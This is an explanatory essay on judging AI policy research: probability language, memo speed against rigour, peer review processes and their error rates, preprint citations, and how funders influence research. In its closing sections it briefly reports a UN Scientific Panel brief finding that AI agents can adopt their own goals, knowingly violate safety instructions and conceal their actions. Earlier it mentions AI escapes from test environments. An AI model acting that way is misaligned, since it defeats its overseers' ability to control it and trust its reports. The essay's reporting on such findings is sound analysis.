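The standard treats confidence separately from likelihood. Likelihood describes the event, while confidence describes how good the basis for the estimate is. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them. In the incident memo, the inference about New York might read:

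> The break-in likely (55–80%) fell outside New York's law as well. Our confidence is moderate because the definitions nearly match but no official has applied New York's definition.

Printing the probability range next to the word helps because few readers will look up the scale. "Could" and "may" are much less useful because they fit almost any probability.

A writer in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, objects that the scale is cumbersome and seldom suits a quick email or phone call. The writer recalls debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely" when the customer only needed to know that it was likely. That is a good reason to save the scale for judgements that could change the decision. But the writer also uses "quite unlikely" to mean less than 30% of the time, which doesn't match any range on the official scale, so a reader who knew the scale could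 easily misunderstand.

### Speed against rigour

A memo that arrives late can't inform the decision, and one that is wrong can lead to a bad rule and make the decision-maker less willing to trust the next memo. Suppose the decision-maker would choose the better option 60% of the time without advice, 80% with a two-day memo and 95% with a two-month study. The memo adds 20 percentage points and the study adds 35, but only if the study arrives before the decision. If the decision-maker can have only one, the study is better when its chance of arriving in time exceeds 20 ÷ 35, or about 57%. This assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful and that delay itself does no harm.

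A provisional answer makes sense when a member of Congress must decide now and can revise the decision later, or when further work is unlikely to change the advice. A position on a draft bill usually qualifies, because Congress can still amend the text. An accusation that a named company broke the law needs more care, because a correction may not repair the damage.

A rushed memo can get a lighter review than a long report and still keep four safeguards. A second reader can check the main claims in an hour. Each legal claim can link to the exact section of the law. The first page can give the version number and the date the author last checked the law. If the author later finds an error, they should tell the member directly and correct any public copy, stating whether the recommendation has changed.

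Fast outside analysis seems to have helped improve the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors published a 269-page discussion draft in June 2026, took comments and introduced a narrower bill on 23 July. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post from the Canary Institute, reports that the new bill cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours and extended basic duties to developers with no revenue. In a statement published by Rep. Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Peters said input from researchers, experts and civil society had helped produce a better bill.

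Peters had a reason to praise the process, and his statement doesn't link any comment to a particular change. New York had already chosen a 72-hour deadline, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in a week before the sponsors introduced the bill, so either could explain the shorter deadline. The Canary Institute's author had complained about the exemption for developers without revenue, but only in a post two days before this one. That was at most two days before the bill, too late to explain the change.

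The post also shows how speed can lead to overstatement. It concludes that any escape from a test environment would require a federal report within 72 hours, "period", but later asks the sponsors to define "loss of control" to secure that interpretation. A congressional aide who read only the first passage would think the question was settled.

### Telling analysis from advocacy

A document's label is a poor guide to what kind of document it is. The AI Now Institute, for example, files testimony to Congress, comments to regulators and a speech at a German Green Party conference under "policy brief".

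ODNI's standard forbids analysts from shaping their assessments to favour a policy. A policy memo has to recommend something, so it is better judged by how its author reached the recommendation. The tests for one-sided legal analysis also apply. In the incident memo, for example, the point about busy engineers should appear about as strongly as a supporter of the 15-day deadline would put it.

The memo should also mention the existing 24-hour deadline for imminent danger, because this fact weakens its case the most. Leaving it out would make the benefit of a 72-hour deadline look much larger.

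It is harder to tell whether the author chose the conclusion beforehand. Warning signs include a client who specified the answer, no mention of what would change the advice, and an author who has never published anything unwelcome to their own side. None of these proves bias, since an honest researcher can keep reaching the same conclusion.

The Canary Institute's post covers contrary evidence fairly well. The institute welcomes the FRONTIER Act but points out that the bill lacks whistleblower protections and gives the government no power to investigate incidents. It also wants regulators to be able to lower the bill's compute threshold. The more critical *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* also identifies their inability to do so as a weakness. The institute discloses that it is preparing comments for the sponsors and offers briefings to congressional staff. But the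 post largely assumes that federal oversight is needed and gives little attention to developers' compliance costs, so it is more useful for improving the bill than for deciding whether to vote for it.

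## Review before publication

A rushed memo may get an hour of review from one other person. A longer study can get months of review before publication or none, and readers often can't tell which by looking at it. Papers described as "reviewed" can also differ greatly in who chose the reviewers and whether anyone could block publication.

### Five routes to publication

If the researcher who wrote the memo on incident reporting expands it into a 30-page paper and submits it to an academic journal, an editor reads it first and may reject it straight away. Otherwise the editor asks two or three experts, usually anonymous, to recommend acceptance, changes or rejection. The researcher revises the paper, the experts often read it again, and the editor decides. This can take from six months to two years, according to research cited in *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang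 and Han, 2025), so Congress may vote on the bill before the review is finished.

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which review papers on a fixed schedule. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe how they ran the 2021 NeurIPS conference. Authors submitted anonymised papers by 28 May. Area chairs, who each oversaw a batch of papers, recommended reviewers, and almost every paper had at least three reviews by 3 August. Authors then had a week to reply before the reviewers discussed the paper and the area chair recommended a decision. Authors heard the result on 28 September. The conference accepted about a quarter of the 9,122 submissions.

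At most American law reviews, student editors choose the articles, though some leading reviews also consult professors. Authors can submit to dozens of law reviews at once and use an offer from one to get a quick answer from a more prestigious one. After accepting an article, students check its footnotes against the sources more thoroughly than most scientific journals do. But the students may not be able to tell whether a technical claim about AI is right.

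Think tanks usually arrange their own reviews, but preprint servers don't arrange any. At arXiv, the main server for computer science, volunteer moderators check that a submission is scholarly and in the right category, but not that its findings are correct.

| Route | Who picks reviewers | Who can block publication | Typical time | What readers see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | The editor | The editor | Six months to two years | The final article, sometimes the reviews |
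| Computer science conference | Area chairs | Programme chairs | About four months | The paper and, at NeurIPS, the reviews of accepted papers |
| Student-edited law review | Student editors, if they consult anyone | Student editors | Days to months for a decision, then months of editing | The final article, often an earlier draft |
| Think tank | Usually managers | Usually managers | Days to months | The report, sometimes the reviewers' names |
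| Preprint server | Nobody | Moderators, on limited grounds | Usually a few days | Every version, with its date |

A journal or conference that rejects a paper can't stop it from appearing elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, found where 680 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared. A think tank that refuses to publish an employee's paper may be able to stop it from appearing elsewhere, because it may own the work.

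### Review inside think tanks

RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022) lists six standards. RAND introduced its first set in 1997 and has revised it four times. Reviewers apply the standards to finished products, and project teams also use them at the start and during the work. The last column of the table applies each one to an imaginary study of chip tracking:

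| Standard | What RAND asks for | In a study of chip tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Contact with people who have a stake in the problem | Ask customs officers and data centre owners how chips move |
| Inclusion | Fair treatment of the full range of views, weighed by evidence | Present the chip industry's objections accurately |
| Relevance | Useful, timely and feasible work | Finish before Congress votes |
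| Rigour | Sound methods, and recommendations that follow from the findings | Test the system against people trying to cheat it |
| Transparency | Clear records of funding, data, assumptions and limitations | Publish the assumptions behind the cost estimate |
| Legitimacy | Ethical, independent research without conflicts of interest | Keep chip makers from controlling the conclusions |

The standards can conflict. A team rushing to finish before a vote may have to skip the hostile test. The standards are also aims rather than procedures, and they don't specify how many people review a report or whether a reviewer can block it.

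According to RAND's standard notice, all its research reports undergo rigorous peer review. Its working papers come with a much weaker assurance. For example, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a working paper that draws on interviews with 16 practitioners about experiments that measure how much AI helps people with a task. According to the notice on that paper, RAND approved it for circulation but may not have had it formally edited or peer reviewed, and the series is meant to attract informal review. The paper is described as a "report" in the summary on the same page, so readers need to look for the name of the series. Citing it as "a RAND report" may overstate how much review it received.

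RTI Press's *Information and Instructions for Reviewers* sets out firmer rules for the publishing arm of RTI, an American research institute. Most manuscripts need at least two formal reviews by experts from inside or outside RTI, and two editors also read every manuscript. Reviewers know who the author is but remain anonymous themselves. They must decline if they have a clear conflict of interest, and they are not allowed to use language models. Research and policy briefs need only one review, which makes sense for short documents. But officials are more likely to read a brief than a long report, so the most influential version of a study may get less review than the full report.

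On Think Tanks describes a model process in which review is mandatory and in writing. The policy should cover:

- which products need review
- who chooses the reviewers
- the criteria they apply
- the form their comments take
- how the organisation resolves disputes between reviewer and author
- how far the reviewer is responsible for problems found later

Review criteria usually include whether the product meets the terms of the contract or grant. This protects both the quality of the work and the think tank's relationship with its client. A client who sees drafts may also push for its own changes.

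Review is looser in practice than in the model. Among ten think tanks in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, nine had a review policy, but only four of those had a written one. Seven required written reviews. Some think tanks elsewhere exempt senior staff from review, though their reports may well attract the most attention.

AI governance publications vary in what they disclose. RAND's notices at least tell readers whether to expect peer review. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment, disclose that it grew out of an expert workshop that Carnegie held with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. They also explain that its 24 authors don't necessarily agree with every point. This helps readers judge how much consensus the paper represents, but a list of authors is no substitute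 for a list of reviewers. Thanking people "for comments" isn't enough either, because someone may have read two pages or disagreed with the conclusion. A more useful note would be:

> An outside lawyer and a colleague who did not work on the project reviewed the full draft. Our research director chose both reviewers and could have stopped publication. The lawyer disagreed with our reading of section 3, and we explain why in the appendix.

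### How much unreviewed work reaches officials

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* gives the most direct count of preprint citations for the United States. It covers 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information related to AI. The comments cited research articles 4,451 times, and 1,867 of those citations (41.9%) were to papers that were still preprints when the comment was submitted. Those citations referred to 921 different preprints, of which 401 (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

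If published and unpublished preprints were cited equally often, about 24% of all research citations would be to papers that had still not appeared in a reviewed venue. Some will appear later, as up to 66% of computer science preprints eventually did by an older estimate. But an official who read the preprint may not have seen what changed in the published version.

Every type of commenter cited preprints. The share ranged from 26% for trade associations and coalitions to 51% for civil society organisations, but the differences were not statistically significant after the researchers accounted for comment length and repeated comments from the same organisations. Preprints made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38.5% for universities, but this comparison was exploratory and included only 117 business self-citations.

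The study measures what people sent to agencies, which may differ from what the agencies used. It cites an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments were not accompanied by a change to the binding text. Research articles were also a minority of the evidence. Businesses, for example, cited websites far more often, and most websites are not peer reviewed.

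*Honest Brokers* compares its 41.9% with a finding by Suh and Byrne (2025), which it describes as a rise in preprint citation in AI policy documents from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. The two percentages may not measure the same thing. In an earlier study of the same years, Suh and colleagues counted academic papers that cited at least one arXiv preprint, and explicitly excluded official policy documents. Pooling their figures for the United States, Europe and South Korea gives a rise from about 4% to 38%, close to the numbers attributed to Suh and Byrne. If the later study used the same measure, a paper with one preprint among 60 references would count as much as a paper that cited only preprints, and the similarity to 41.9% would be a coincidence.

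Suh and colleagues searched for papers containing "AI" and "policy", but in reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error, a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. The search could therefore include technical papers that have nothing to do with government. The preprint also gives the 2024 figure for Europe as 38.4% in a table and 48.1% in the text. The table's counts support the lower figure, and a careful reviewer might have caught the discrepancy.

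Peer review doesn't ensure that opposing sides use the same evidence. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, studied American congressional committee documents and publications from 121 left- or right-leaning think tanks. Only 5–6% of the scientific papers were cited by both sides, compared with the 12–13% expected if citations were unrelated to party. Most papers had only one citation, which can't come from both sides, so the researchers also looked at papers with at least two. Among think tank documents, 20.5% of these were cited by both sides, compared with an expected 50.6%.

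Even when a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank both wrote about the minimum wage, only one of the 62 papers they cited between them appeared in both sets of documents. The left-leaning one concentrated on who gains and loses income, and the right-leaning one on jobs. Each could have cited sound, peer-reviewed studies and still left out much of the relevant evidence.

Few of the papers in this study were preprints. The highest share, about 3.4%, was among papers cited only by right-leaning think tanks. The data end in 2021 and cover all policy subjects, so they don't measure how divided the evidence on AI is. Northwestern University's *Bipartisan-cited science is powerful but rare* summarises a later analysis by the same team, which found more shared citations in economics than in subjects such as race and climate. The analysis also found that papers cited by both sides were more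 likely to be among the most cited in their field.

### What peer review catches

*Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, describes an experiment that tested how well reviewers catch mistakes. Researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers, then sent the papers to more than 600 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The average reviewer found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine major errors.

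A journal uses several reviewers, which helps. If three reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of catching a given error, the probability that all three miss it is 0.7³, or 34%, so they would miss about three of the nine major errors. In practice they would probably miss more, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. However, a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw may stop looking and recommend rejection, which can keep the paper from being published even if the reviewer hasn't found every error.

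Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies and concluded that training peer reviewers may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. AI may help more. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on 100 planted errors. The best single system caught 71, but the test did not measure false alarms.

Reviewers also judge whether a paper is good enough to publish, and two groups reviewing the same paper often disagree. In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers gave 882 papers to two independent committees, which disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%. If the committees had decided at random with the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%.

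The 23% disagreement rate makes the process look more consistent than it was, because most of the agreement was about rejections. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, but only 99 papers were accepted by both. About half of the accepted papers would have changed under a different committee. Cohen's kappa is about 0.34. The 882 papers also included 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and these withdrawals were counted as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 27% of papers.

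The two committees also disagreed about papers that were not borderline. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but reached the opposite conclusion from the other. They agreed even less about which papers were best. One picked 29 for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A prize or a place on the main stage is therefore weak evidence that a paper is better than the others at the conference.

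Cortes and Lawrence had run the same experiment in 2014 with similar results, and the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. After adjusting for how generous each reviewer was, they estimated that about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Seven years later, they found no significant correlation between accepted papers' review scores and citation counts, although rejected papers' scores did correlate with later citations. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect, and citations measure attention more than accuracy. Still, the result suggests treating acceptance as a sign that a paper passed a basic check.

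A finding can pass review before publication and still be false. In one large project, researchers repeated 100 studies from three prestigious psychology journals, and only 36% of the repeats produced a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), who recount this project in *Reproducibility*, want AI researchers to register their plans in advance, use larger samples and publish negative results, so that policymakers have better evidence.

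*Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 economics paper, linked high public debt to slow growth, and supporters of government spending cuts often cited it. It appeared in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, but in an issue of conference papers that did not go through the journal's usual review. In 2013 other economists obtained the paper's spreadsheet and found, among other problems, that a formula had left out five countries. Reviewers might well have missed the error anyway, since many never open the data.

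### The preprint that MIT disowned

In late 2024, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a preprint on arXiv. It described an experiment with 1,018 scientists at a large American company, in which randomly chosen teams got an AI tool for designing materials before other teams did. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Newspapers covered the results, and two prominent MIT economists praised them.

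In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research questioned the study, and the two economists took the concerns to MIT. After an internal investigation, MIT announced in May that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked arXiv to withdraw the preprint and a leading economics journal to stop considering it. MIT cited student privacy law and did not explain what it had found. It said it was speaking publicly about an unpublished paper because the paper was already influencing discussions about AI's effect on science.

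Ordinary peer review might not have caught the problem with this preprint, because reviewers normally assume that the data exist. Economists could find the design impressive, but someone who knew how materials laboratories work was better placed to find the results implausible. Asking for a letter from the company, the agreement for using its data and the record of ethics approval could have tested the study earlier. Anyone about to base a policy on a surprising result from secret data should ask for the same evidence, even if a journal has published the result.

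### arXiv's limits on review and position papers

In October 2025 arXiv tightened its computer science rules for review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view. Authors must now show that a journal or conference has accepted the paper after peer review. Review at a conference workshop generally isn't enough. AI tools had made these papers quick to write, and arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated lists of sources. Its moderators had previously accepted some such papers at their discretion, so arXiv called this a change in practice, not policy.

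The limits matter for AI governance because many of the field's papers are surveys or arguments. Bommasani's paper urging NeurIPS to lead scientific consensus on AI policy would meet the requirement because NeurIPS reviewed and accepted it. *Reproducibility* appeared at a workshop, so it would need further review before being posted today if moderators classed it as a position paper. Researchers can still post a study that reports new data, such as a count of models above a compute threshold, without review.

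Moderators will spend less time on low-quality surveys, but authors with a timely argument may have to wait months or publish elsewhere. If they move to SSRN or an institute's website, the share of citations to arXiv preprints could fall even if the amount of unreviewed work does not.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments can also commission a review of a whole field. In November 2023 the British government, with support from 28 countries and the European Union, commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to Pouget and colleagues, a diverse group of writers drafted the interim edition, and comments came from a panel with representatives from 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations, and from senior advisers in universities, companies, civil society and government.

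The chair had full editorial control, so panel members could object to the report but not block its publication. The Irish representative published a short dissent that called the report's tone "excessively negative". Few journals let readers see both a paper and an objection to it.

The interim edition came out in May 2024, six months after it was commissioned. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) typically takes five to seven years to produce a report. A report on AI that took that long would describe systems that nobody uses any more. Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. Critics say that this process also weakens the findings.

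The AI report was produced quickly by involving a narrower range of people. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and the British government set the procedures alone. The public had no way to contribute. The report covered only the risks of advanced, general-purpose AI, although many governments care at least as much about the benefits. It used published sources, some without peer review, and had no way to include companies' confidential data. Requiring peer review would have excluded much of the newest research, and accepting company data would have meant relying on figures that other scientists couldn't check.

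Pouget and colleagues doubt that one process can be fast, rigorous and inclusive at once. They recommend a slower United Nations report that governments help to write and a separate yearly report on advanced AI led by independent scientists. In 2025 the United Nations created a scientific panel on AI made up of independent experts rather than government representatives. The panel is therefore closer to the second model than to the one they wanted the United Nations to adopt.

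## Funding disclosure and sponsor influence

Reviewers can check a study's methods but rarely see its grant agreement. A sponsor, meaning whoever pays for a study or for the organisation that produces it, can influence the research without anyone falsifying a result.

### Four routes of influence

Sponsors decide which questions get studied. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes a research council that American tobacco companies set up in 1954. The council paid for much good science, but most of its money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and some went to studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Similarly, a chip maker could fund ten sound studies of the costs of location tracking and none of how much smuggling it prevents.

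Sponsors also affect who gets hired. A foundation that pays for fellowships can influence research by choosing fellows who already agree with it, even if it never tells them what to think.

A sponsor can influence how authors frame their results in the title, summary and recommendations, even when the data stay the same. According to leaked documents, Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some research.

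The last way sponsors influence research is by preventing studies from being done or published. The tobacco council's lawyers refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive, so the council didn't fund those studies. A company that controls the data can also block the publication of finished work, as happened to one of Scheuerman's studies. This kind of influence is the hardest to detect because readers have nothing to examine.

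### Telling influence from agreement

Suppose 100 researchers study whether governments should license AI developers, and 50 of them favour licensing. A sponsor who also favours it gives grants to 20 of those 50. Support for licensing is then 100% among funded researchers and 38% (30 of 80) among the rest, even though the grants changed nobody's mind.

A sponsor can influence the literature even if every author is honest and every paper is independent. Suppose 100 researchers are evenly split on licensing, and a sponsor funds 20 of those who favour it. If each funded researcher writes two papers and everyone else writes one, 70 of the 120 papers (58%) favour licensing.

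A researcher could test whether funding changes conclusions by studying institutes that change funders. For example, the share of an institute's papers opposing licensing might fall from 60% to 40% after it loses a company's grant. If the share at similar institutes fell from 60% to 50% over the same period, a general trend could account for 10 of the 20 points, and the lost grant might explain the other 10. But the company may have left because the institute's views were already changing, so the researcher would also need to check whether the shift began before the grant ended.

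Researchers can also compare funded and unfunded work by the same authors, which largely controls for differences in underlying views. But this can miss a sponsor's influence on authors who soften their unfunded papers too because they hope for another grant.

Comparing drafts with final texts can reveal changes in framing. Coders who don't know which version came first would judge which one favors the sponsor more. If 18 of 20 substantive edits made after the sponsor's comments favor the sponsor, someone should check whether the evidence justified them. Institutes would need to keep dated drafts, and the comparison can't show which questions the sponsor declined to fund. Interviews like those by Wei and colleagues can identify suspected routes of influence but can't measure their effect.

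### What medicine has measured

The best evidence comes from medicine. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review, combined evidence from 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who had sponsored them:

| Outcome | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% interval | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | Moderate |
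| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | Very low |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | Not stated in the summary |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The interval for harms is too wide to support a conclusion.

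Sponsored studies did not have worse methods than other studies by the usual tests, and they did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). The bias must therefore come from something those tests miss. It may come from the choice of comparison, since a new drug looks better against a weak dose of its rival. Readers of AI policy research should likewise check which alternatives a study left out, as well as whether it handled its data properly.

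A study can be consistent with the Cochrane review even if it finds no significant link between funding and conclusions. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of infant formula trials, found no significant link, but 32 of 40 industry trials (80%) reached positive conclusions, compared with 7 of 11 trials with other declared funding (64%). The ratio of 1.26 is close to the Cochrane figures, but 11 trials are too few to show whether the difference was due to chance. Small samples may also explain some of the disagreement in surgery, where five studies found a link and six did not, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*.

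The choice of statistic can exaggerate the effect of industry funding. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Favourable results were therefore 1.15 times as likely in the industry-only trials, but a reader could take the published odds ratio of 2.9 to mean "almost three times as likely".

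These findings are a reason to suspect sponsor influence in AI governance research, but the numbers don't transfer. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most clinical trials declare their funding and many are similar enough to compare. AI policy papers often have no funding declaration and are too different from one another to compare. A drug company's preferred result is also clear, while an AI company might oppose a licensing law because of its cost or support it because it would hurt smaller rivals.

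Policy reports often summarise other people's research, so medical reviews may be a closer comparison, though the evidence of influence there is weaker. Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019), in *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, found it uncertain whether financial conflicts are associated with a review's results, but they still advise reading the conclusions of reviews with such conflicts sceptically.

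### Technology companies and academics

Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for ties to 14 large technology companies. Direct funding means a grant or award to the professor. "Any tie" adds past employment, including internships, and company money for graduate study. The study's counts give these shares:

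| Professors | Direct funding, where known | Direct funding, out of everyone | Any tie, where known | Any tie, out of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science (267) | 52% | 29% | 84% | 47% |
| Working on AI (135) | 58% | 36% | 88% | 56% |
| Published on AI ethics (49) | 58% | 39% | 97% | 65% |

The study's best-known figure is 97%. It could determine whether 33 of the ethics researchers had ties, and 32 of them did. It had too little information about the other 16, so the share of all 49 with ties could be from 65% to 98%, and the share with direct funding from 39% to 71%. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, repeats the 88% and the 97% as shares of all the professors in each group, without mentioning the missing information.

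Direct funding was as common among AI researchers in general as among those who had published on ethics, so the figures are not evidence that companies were singling out ethics for grants. The published tables also appear to contain a copying error. The Stanford and Berkeley rows for AI researchers' ties match those for ethics researchers, so the rows for the four universities don't add up to the totals.

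Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that companies intended to influence academics, and they warn against generalising from four elite universities. They did not test whether professors with ties reached different conclusions. They count a doctoral fellowship from ten years ago the same as a large current grant.

Newer studies have the same limitation, as they show that companies are prominent in AI research but not that they bias it. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues examined 78,187 papers on language processing and found that industry's presence among the authors grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022. Hiscott cites a 2024 paper which found that AI publications written entirely by industry authors were about 73% more likely to be highly cited than those written entirely by academics.

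### Companies and their associations

The main objection to company funding is that AI companies gain or lose money from the rules that researchers recommend. Companies that sell protection, such as a security vendor linked to a paper about AI-driven ransomware, have a similar interest. Google itself used this argument when it questioned critical work by the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog, because its rival Oracle funded it.

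Defenders of company funding reply that useful research often depends on companies' resources. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that critical work is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies protect as trade secrets, and they think most academics are well-intentioned. They want laws that give unaffiliated researchers access, which would weaken the case for accepting company funding.

Company researchers also publish findings that make AI look dangerous. Hiscott's cynical explanation is that overstating a risk makes the industry look like the only group able to manage it. That may be true in some cases, but if reassuring and alarming findings both count as proof of self-interest, no finding could count against the theory. Critics should therefore say in advance what result would change their minds.

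Industry associations are open about whom they represent, which makes them less misleading than a neutral-sounding institute with the same donors. But a membership list doesn't show who paid for a particular study or who insisted on its wording. The Semiconductor Industry Association called chip tracking "potentially infeasible", although one of its members, Nvidia, later required it of some customers. An association can reply that it has to speak for many companies and that its members know the costs better than outsiders do. Those are good reasons to read its cost data if it publishes the assumptions.

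### Philanthropies concerned with catastrophic risk

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a major funder of research on catastrophic risks from AI. Most of its money has come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Critics say that its grants draw attention away from discrimination, loss of privacy and other present harms. They also point to its links with the industry. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30m in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

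The funder's defenders answer that few others would pay for this research when it began, and that many grant recipients were worried about AI long before they received any money. The funder also publishes a database of its grants with amounts and dates, which is more than many sponsors do. The concentration of funding is harder to defend. If one philanthropy supports most of the institutes working on a question, agreement among those institutes is weaker evidence than it looks, even if the philanthropy never comments on a draft.

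In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards speculative dangers. The programme's supporters said that it had no policy agenda and that Congress needed the expertise. That December, Politico reported that companies including Google and Microsoft were helping to pay for other AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Objections to one arrangement also apply to the other unless there is a relevant difference between them.

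Politico also reported that month that RAND had received over $15m from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The timing suggests that the grants may have influenced the advice, but shared views could also explain both, since RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked on catastrophic risks long before the grants. Dated drafts of the order would show what RAND's staff changed, but not whether they would have given the same advice without the grants.

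The sum was less than 5% of RAND's yearly revenue, but it could have been a large share of RAND's AI budget, which is the more relevant comparison.

The survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues drew similar objections. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, declined to take part because many questions were written from the perspective of people worried about extinction. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that the team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

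Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is worth knowing whether AI researchers are worried about extinction. She said that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought.

The objections to the survey questions would be just as strong if a university had paid for the study. A critic could test them by surveying a new sample and giving half the respondents questions written by someone with the opposite view. If the answers barely changed, neither the wording nor the funder's influence on it could explain much of the result.

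### Ties within the UN's AI panel

On 21 September 2026, the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. Four days later, Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed.

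The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) assumes that members may have conflicts of interest. It requires candidates to disclose all conflicts when nominated and to keep doing so if appointed, whereas a draft that the UN (2025) circulated that June only encouraged disclosure. A member who declares a conflict therefore complies with this rule, so writing that the member "acknowledges" a conflict wrongly suggests a breach.

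The resolution does not specify whether members' declarations should be published, who should review them or when a member should withdraw from a discussion. The UN's *FAQ* says that mandatory disclosure and members' service in a personal capacity help keep the panel's advice impartial. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the declarations. Oweke notes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments left the panel's leaders to write its procedures.

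Some ties are already public. Of the 40 members, Oweke counts four whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) lists Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft among the members. The resolution allows at most two members from any one organisation but sets no limit for the industry as a whole. Employment is usually a closer tie than a shared donor, though readers can also take it into account more easily.

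In its brief, the UN Scientific Panel on AI found that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. An investor in OpenAI would be unlikely to want that published, but a philanthropist who wants stricter rules might welcome it, so readers can't tell from the brief whether ties to donors mattered. To judge that, they would need to know which panel members had ties, who drafted the brief and whether members without ties reached the same conclusions.

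The UN Scientific Panel on AI has only partly disclosed its funding. In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's first report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions. They said this was not evidence of capture.

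### What to disclose

A useful disclosure tells readers how much the author or organisation depends on the sponsor and what the sponsor could do to the text. For an invented study of chip tracking, it might include:

| Item | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $400,000 from a chip maker | "Supported by" could mean $5,000 or $5m |
| Dates | 2026–2027, with renewal under discussion | Authors may want to please a sponsor who is about to decide on renewal |
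| Share of budget | 4% of the institute's income, 50% of its AI programme | The first figure alone hides the programme's dependence |
| Restrictions | The grant covers only the costs of tracking | Explains why the study ignores the benefits |
| Rights over drafts | The sponsor could suggest corrections but not block publication | Shows whether the sponsor could affect the framing |
| Authors' shareholdings | One author owns $20,000 of the sponsor's shares | The author could profit from the conclusion |

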